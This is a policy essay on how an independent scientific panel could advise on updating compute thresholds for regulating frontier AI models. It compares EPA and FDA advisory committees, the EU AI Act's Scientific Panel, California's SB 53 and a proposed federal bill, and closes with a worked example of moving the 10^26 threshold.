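Lawmakers would still have to specify which models they want to cover. If they want only the most advanced, the threshold should generally rise as the leading companies' training runs grow. If they want every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, because that ability remains dangerous after the leading companies have built more advanced models. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth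 would be a reason to raise the threshold for lawmakers who want to regulate only the frontier, but those worried about weapons might want to cover all of them.

No scientific panel can settle that choice. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause in the law that states what future updates should cover and where they must stop. Without one, each panel member would have to guess the lawmakers' aim, and members could disagree about the threshold even if they agreed on all the evidence.

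The panel should also be free to recommend measures other than compute. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published a collection of outside studies on ways to classify AI models. One of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because harms such as biased answers matter more when a model has many users. Arnold and Bernardo compare possible measures by how closely they track risk, how hard they are to evade, how clear they are and how well they stay accurate over time. They think compute is clear and fairly hard to evade, but adapts less well to change than tests of a model's capabilities.

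Some writers want AI regulation to be much more like the FDA's. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI?*, urges governments to seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models. Experts could then advise on individual models, as FDA committees do on drugs. But lawmakers would still have to decide which AI models needed approval, unless all of them did, so a threshold panel would be useful with or without an approval system.

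### Yearly reviews with a range

The Clean Air Act gives the EPA five years for each review, and the agency often takes longer. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 243 in five years. A compute threshold meant to track that capability would be useless long before the review ended. With yearly reviews, the threshold would be off by a factor of three by the next decision, which is tolerable for a rough filter.

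A yearly review is practical if the panel updates a standard set of estimates instead of reassessing all the science. When the EPA revised the fine particle limit in 2024, it similarly relied in part on a supplement to its 2019 assessment. Arnold and Bernardo acknowledge that frequent changes could make it hard for companies to plan. Their remedies include predictable review dates, advance notice, limits on the size of each update, and enough staff to make urgent changes between reviews. A law could, for instance, let an agency move the threshold by up to a factor of ten and leave larger changes to the legislature.

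CASAC's habit of recommending a range would also suit AI, because estimates of training efficiency are uncertain. But an official choosing from a range such as 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 needs to know what each end would do, so the panel should estimate how many developers each candidate threshold would cover and which models with known dangerous abilities it would miss. The panel should keep these estimates separate from its advice on how cautious to be, as CASAC learned to do after losing the argument over the 2008 ozone limit.

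### Reasons for rejecting the advice

The EPA must explain when it departs from its clean air advisers' recommendations, which gives them an influence that FDA committees lack. The same rule would work for AI if an agency set the threshold. An official who disputed the panel's estimates would need a scientific reason, and one who accepted them but chose a different threshold from the panel's would have to explain why.

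The duty would restrict an AI agency less than it restricts the EPA, which is not allowed to consider costs when it sets air quality limits. An AI official could reasonably cite the burden on small companies or a shortage of inspectors, and a court would seldom second-guess that reason. Even so, readers could tell whether the agency had rejected the panel's science or made a political choice.

The agency should also have to explain, by a fixed date after the panel reports, any decision to leave the threshold unchanged. Delay keeps old air quality limits in force, and it would do the same for AI thresholds. The duty cannot work in the same way where a legislature sets the threshold, as in California, because courts do not make legislators justify their votes. California could instead require its Department of Technology to explain any recommendation that differed from a panel's.

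In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to set a number. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) overstates the ruling when it argues that Congress can no longer leave important definitions to agencies. LawAI raises a related risk, the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency claims authority over something of great economic or political significance. A law that plainly lets the agency raise or lower the threshold, within stated limits, would reduce both risks.

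### Secure seats

A duty to explain gives officials a reason to choose advisers who agree with them, as the struggles over CASAC show. Members of a threshold panel would therefore need more secure seats than most FDA and EPA advisers have. If members served single four-year terms and a quarter of the terms ended each year, a new administration would need more than two years to appoint a majority.

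The EU protects members from dismissal during their terms, but does less to protect the panel from being replaced all at once. The European Commission's rules put all 60 seats on the same two-year cycle, so the Commission could appoint an entirely new panel in 2028 without dismissing anyone. Terms are also renewable, which gives members who want to stay a reason to avoid displeasing the Commission. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

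Protecting panel members from removal without good cause may be hard in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, and it is unclear whether Congress can still protect advisers with no decision-making power. Splitting appointments among several authorities is safer. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have divided its board's seats between the governor and legislative leaders, so no single official could have dismissed everyone.

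Congress should also create the panel by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents, was set up under an executive order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security shut it down while its members were investigating a breach of US telephone companies. A statute does not prevent mass dismissals, as the EPA's committees show, but it obliges the government to appoint replacements eventually. A deadline for filling vacancies would help prevent a gap like the EPA's 13 months without a clean air committee.

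### Company ties in a small field

Many people who understand how to train frontier models work for the companies a threshold would cover, own shares in them or depend on them for research funding. The FDA sometimes grants waivers when it needs a specialist with a conflict of interest. It can also ask members to sit out one meeting and return for the next, but such recusals would not work on a threshold panel because every meeting would concern the same companies.

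It would also be hard to predict how a tie to an AI developer might sway a member's vote. An employee of a leading developer might want a high threshold that exempted the company from some duties, or a low one that burdened smaller rivals. The same difficulty arose in studies of FDA votes, for members with ties to a sponsor's competitors. Excluding people who work for AI developers removes the need to predict the direction of their bias.

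The usual US rules might not exclude AI company employees. A federal ethics regulation lets special government employees on advisory committees take part in some matters that affect their outside employer only as part of a larger group. An AI company's employee could argue that setting a threshold is such a matter, although the argument weakens if only a handful of companies are near the threshold. The law creating the panel should settle whether company employees are excluded.

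The European Commission filled 60 seats while barring employees and contractors of AI providers, so a US panel of about 15 could probably fill its seats under the same rule. The panel would lose first-hand knowledge, since companies keep many of their training methods secret, but the companies could send non-voting engineers to answer its questions.

The rule on shares should be stricter than the EU's, which only requires members to declare them. An investment in a developer near the threshold could be worth far more than a consulting fee, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. A ban would exclude some well-qualified former employees who still hold shares, but they too could be witnesses.

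For research grants, disclosure makes more sense than a ban, because excluding every academic with industry funding could leave too few candidates. Members should disclose the amounts, which the EU does not require on its form. Pham-Kanter found the clearest pro-sponsor lean among FDA advisers whose only financial ties were to the sponsor, so a member who depends on a single developer deserves more scrutiny than one with small grants from several. Members should also disclose money from foundations and campaign groups that want stricter or looser AI laws.

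A member could also vote and then take a job with an affected company. Piller's investigation of later payments to FDA advisers did not show that companies were rewarding votes, but no rule would have prevented them from doing so. The EU's ban on working for AI providers ends with a member's term. A one-year ban after the term on jobs and contracts with developers near the threshold would be a reasonable precaution, though it might put off young researchers who expect to move into industry. If it discouraged too many candidates, a weaker rule could require members to report job talks immediately and stop voting until the talks ended.

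The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, already contains stricter rules for some outsiders. The US House text would require the private organizations that check the largest developers to report their funding sources and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. Congress could apply similar standards to people who advise on which developers the law should cover.

### Data that the agency may not have

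FDA committees rely on the agency's statisticians to check a company's raw data. If a US AI panel relied on its agency in the same way, both might have only the data that companies volunteered, because neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifically lets officials demand training figures for a threshold review.

An AI panel would need much less data than a drug reviewer, perhaps a few dozen figures on each of several dozen models. It could also check a company's compute total in two ways. One is to start with the hardware:

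*operations = number of chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved*

For example, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, would perform about 9.3 × 10^25 operations. The other method uses the size of the model and its training data:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

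Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens would need about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is within about 3% of the hardware estimate, so the two support each other. If the hardware estimate were three times higher, the panel should ask what else the chips were used for. The second formula does not cover reinforcement learning well, because the model generates many attempts at each problem, so the company would have to supply separate records for that stage.

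Companies would object that these figures reveal trade secrets. The European Commission's rules let only a few members see a company's data, after the lead member describes how the group will protect it. The group should include at least one member who doubts the majority's view, since the aducanumab dispute shows how much a dissenting analyst can add. The panel could then publish how many models fell above and below each candidate threshold without naming them.

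Members with security clearance could examine classified capability tests and publish whether they agreed that the tests measured the right abilities, but outside scientists could not check that judgment. Advice that depended heavily on classified tests should therefore carry less weight than advice the panel could defend in public.

### Voting for a number

Simultaneous voting would suit an AI panel because it probably made FDA advisers less likely to follow earlier voters. Each member could write down a threshold and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's choice, and the chair could then reveal them all together. The panel would publish every member's number along with the median, which a single extreme number can barely change.

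A vote for a number would also show disagreements that a yes-or-no vote hides. A member who wanted 9 × 10^25 and one who wanted 10^25 would both vote yes to lowering the threshold from 10^26, though their numbers differ by a factor of nine.

The EU panel's silence procedure, which can count a missing reply as agreement, may be acceptable for approving minutes. It would be a poor way to decide on a threshold, because an apparent majority could consist largely of people who had not read the proposal. In such a small field, public votes could put pressure on members, since a member may hope to work for one of the companies later. But secret ballots would make it impossible to study whether members' ties affected their votes.

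### Starting a review unasked

The FDA decides when to consult its committees, and in 2025 it largely stopped asking them about individual drugs. An AI agency that did not want to change its threshold could likewise avoid consulting its panel. The panel should therefore be able to start a review itself, perhaps with the support of a third of its members so that one person could not force repeated reviews.

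Giving a US panel the right to start its own reviews would require an exception to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, under which a federal officer calls or approves every meeting. The European Commission's rules already give the EU panel this right, and the chair can ask for a hearing with interested groups to gather evidence if at least three members request one. But the EU panel's members do this work unpaid. A US panel would need its own budget, because members could do few reviews in their spare time.

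A sudden discovery could justify an early review. Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations is an example. California had a yearly review under way but no outside panel that could reopen the question.

### A worked example: should 10^26 move?

Suppose that 10^26 operations was the right threshold in January 2026 and that training efficiency then triples in a year. By January 2027 a developer could reach the same capability with 10^26 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. An agency asks a panel of 13 experts whether the threshold should change. Good charge questions would separate the evidence from the policy choice:

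1. How much training compute does a developer now need to match a typical model that took 10^26 operations a year ago? Give a range.
2. How many models and developers would thresholds of 10^25, 3.3 × 10^25 and 10^26 each cover?
3. Which models below 10^26 match covered models on tests of dangerous abilities?
4. How much of the gain comes from methods that a count of training operations largely misses, such as copying a stronger model's outputs or using more computation to answer?
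5. Given the purpose stated in the law, which threshold do you recommend, and what evidence would change your mind?

Most of the data needed to answer these questions belongs to the companies.

| Data | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each model, including reinforcement learning | Developers |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Developers and cloud computing companies |
| Experiments comparing old and new training methods | Mostly developers, with some published research |
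| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Developers and government testing bodies, some of them classified |
| Revenue and spending on AI | Developers, with some figures in public accounts |
| Incidents involving models below the threshold | Developers and sometimes the victims |

Suppose 12 of the 13 members accept that efficiency has tripled. On the last question, eight vote to lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 and five vote to keep it at 10^26. The majority wants to keep covering the same abilities, while the minority thinks those abilities are a year old and no longer at the frontier. Because the panel answered the questions separately, readers can see that its members mostly disagree about what the law is for.

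### What would happen to the recommendation

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so the AI Act already covers general-purpose models trained with 3.3 × 10^25. Applying the majority's reasoning would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24. The Scientific Panel could publish an opinion recommending this, and the Commission could make the change unless the European Parliament or the Council objected.

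The recommendation would probably stall at the Commission, which could reject it without explaining why. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Dozens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, which is an argument for raising the threshold if the AI Office cannot supervise them all. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to the most advanced models, which supports the minority's reasoning.

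In the EU, the Scientific Panel can also issue a qualified alert about a particular model that falls below the threshold. If the panel's 60 members split in the same proportion as the 13 experts, about 37 would support an alert, more than the 31 needed. The AI Office could still close it.

In California, no panel has a formal role, so the experts would have to send their report to the California Department of Technology as outside advice. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it may recommend a new definition so that the law applies to models "at the frontier". The majority would therefore need evidence that some of today's leading models took between 3.3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, not just that last year's abilities now take less compute. McCandlish's disclosure suggests this, but he did not give a figure for each model.

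Either side could cite the findings in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but recognized that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A lower compute threshold would place little burden on small developers, since the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. This weakens the minority's case for keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations.

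If the department agreed with the majority, it would send the recommendation to the Legislature, where the recommendation could stall without a vote. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

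Even if a bill passed in 2027, it would normally not take effect until January 2028. By then, another tripling would have reduced the compute needed for the same capability to 1.1 × 10^25. The panel could recommend the number it expected to be right when the law took effect, but that forecast would be less certain than an estimate for today.

**Congress.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could only raise the threshold, so the recommendation could not be adopted even if all 13 members supported it. The most the under secretary could do is publish the panel's evidence and ask Congress for an amendment. St. George (2026) reported in September, in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

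An upward-only rule prevents an agency from extending its authority to ever smaller developers. That concern is reasonable, but a minimum threshold would address it better. For example, Congress could let the under secretary move the threshold in either direction but not below 10^25. The under secretary could then adopt the majority's number, subject to the usual public comment and 180 days' notice.

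Maldonado instead proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on testing AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The center could then take account of the majority's evidence without waiting for Congress to change a number. Maldonado mentions consulting the private sector but not independent scientists. Adding a panel of independent scientists would be useful, because companies have an interest in whether the definition covers them.

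The federal bill is meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the bill left any of California's duties in place, a federal threshold that could only rise would make it harder for the Department of Technology to recommend lowering the state's threshold, because SB 53 requires the department to follow federal definitions where it can.
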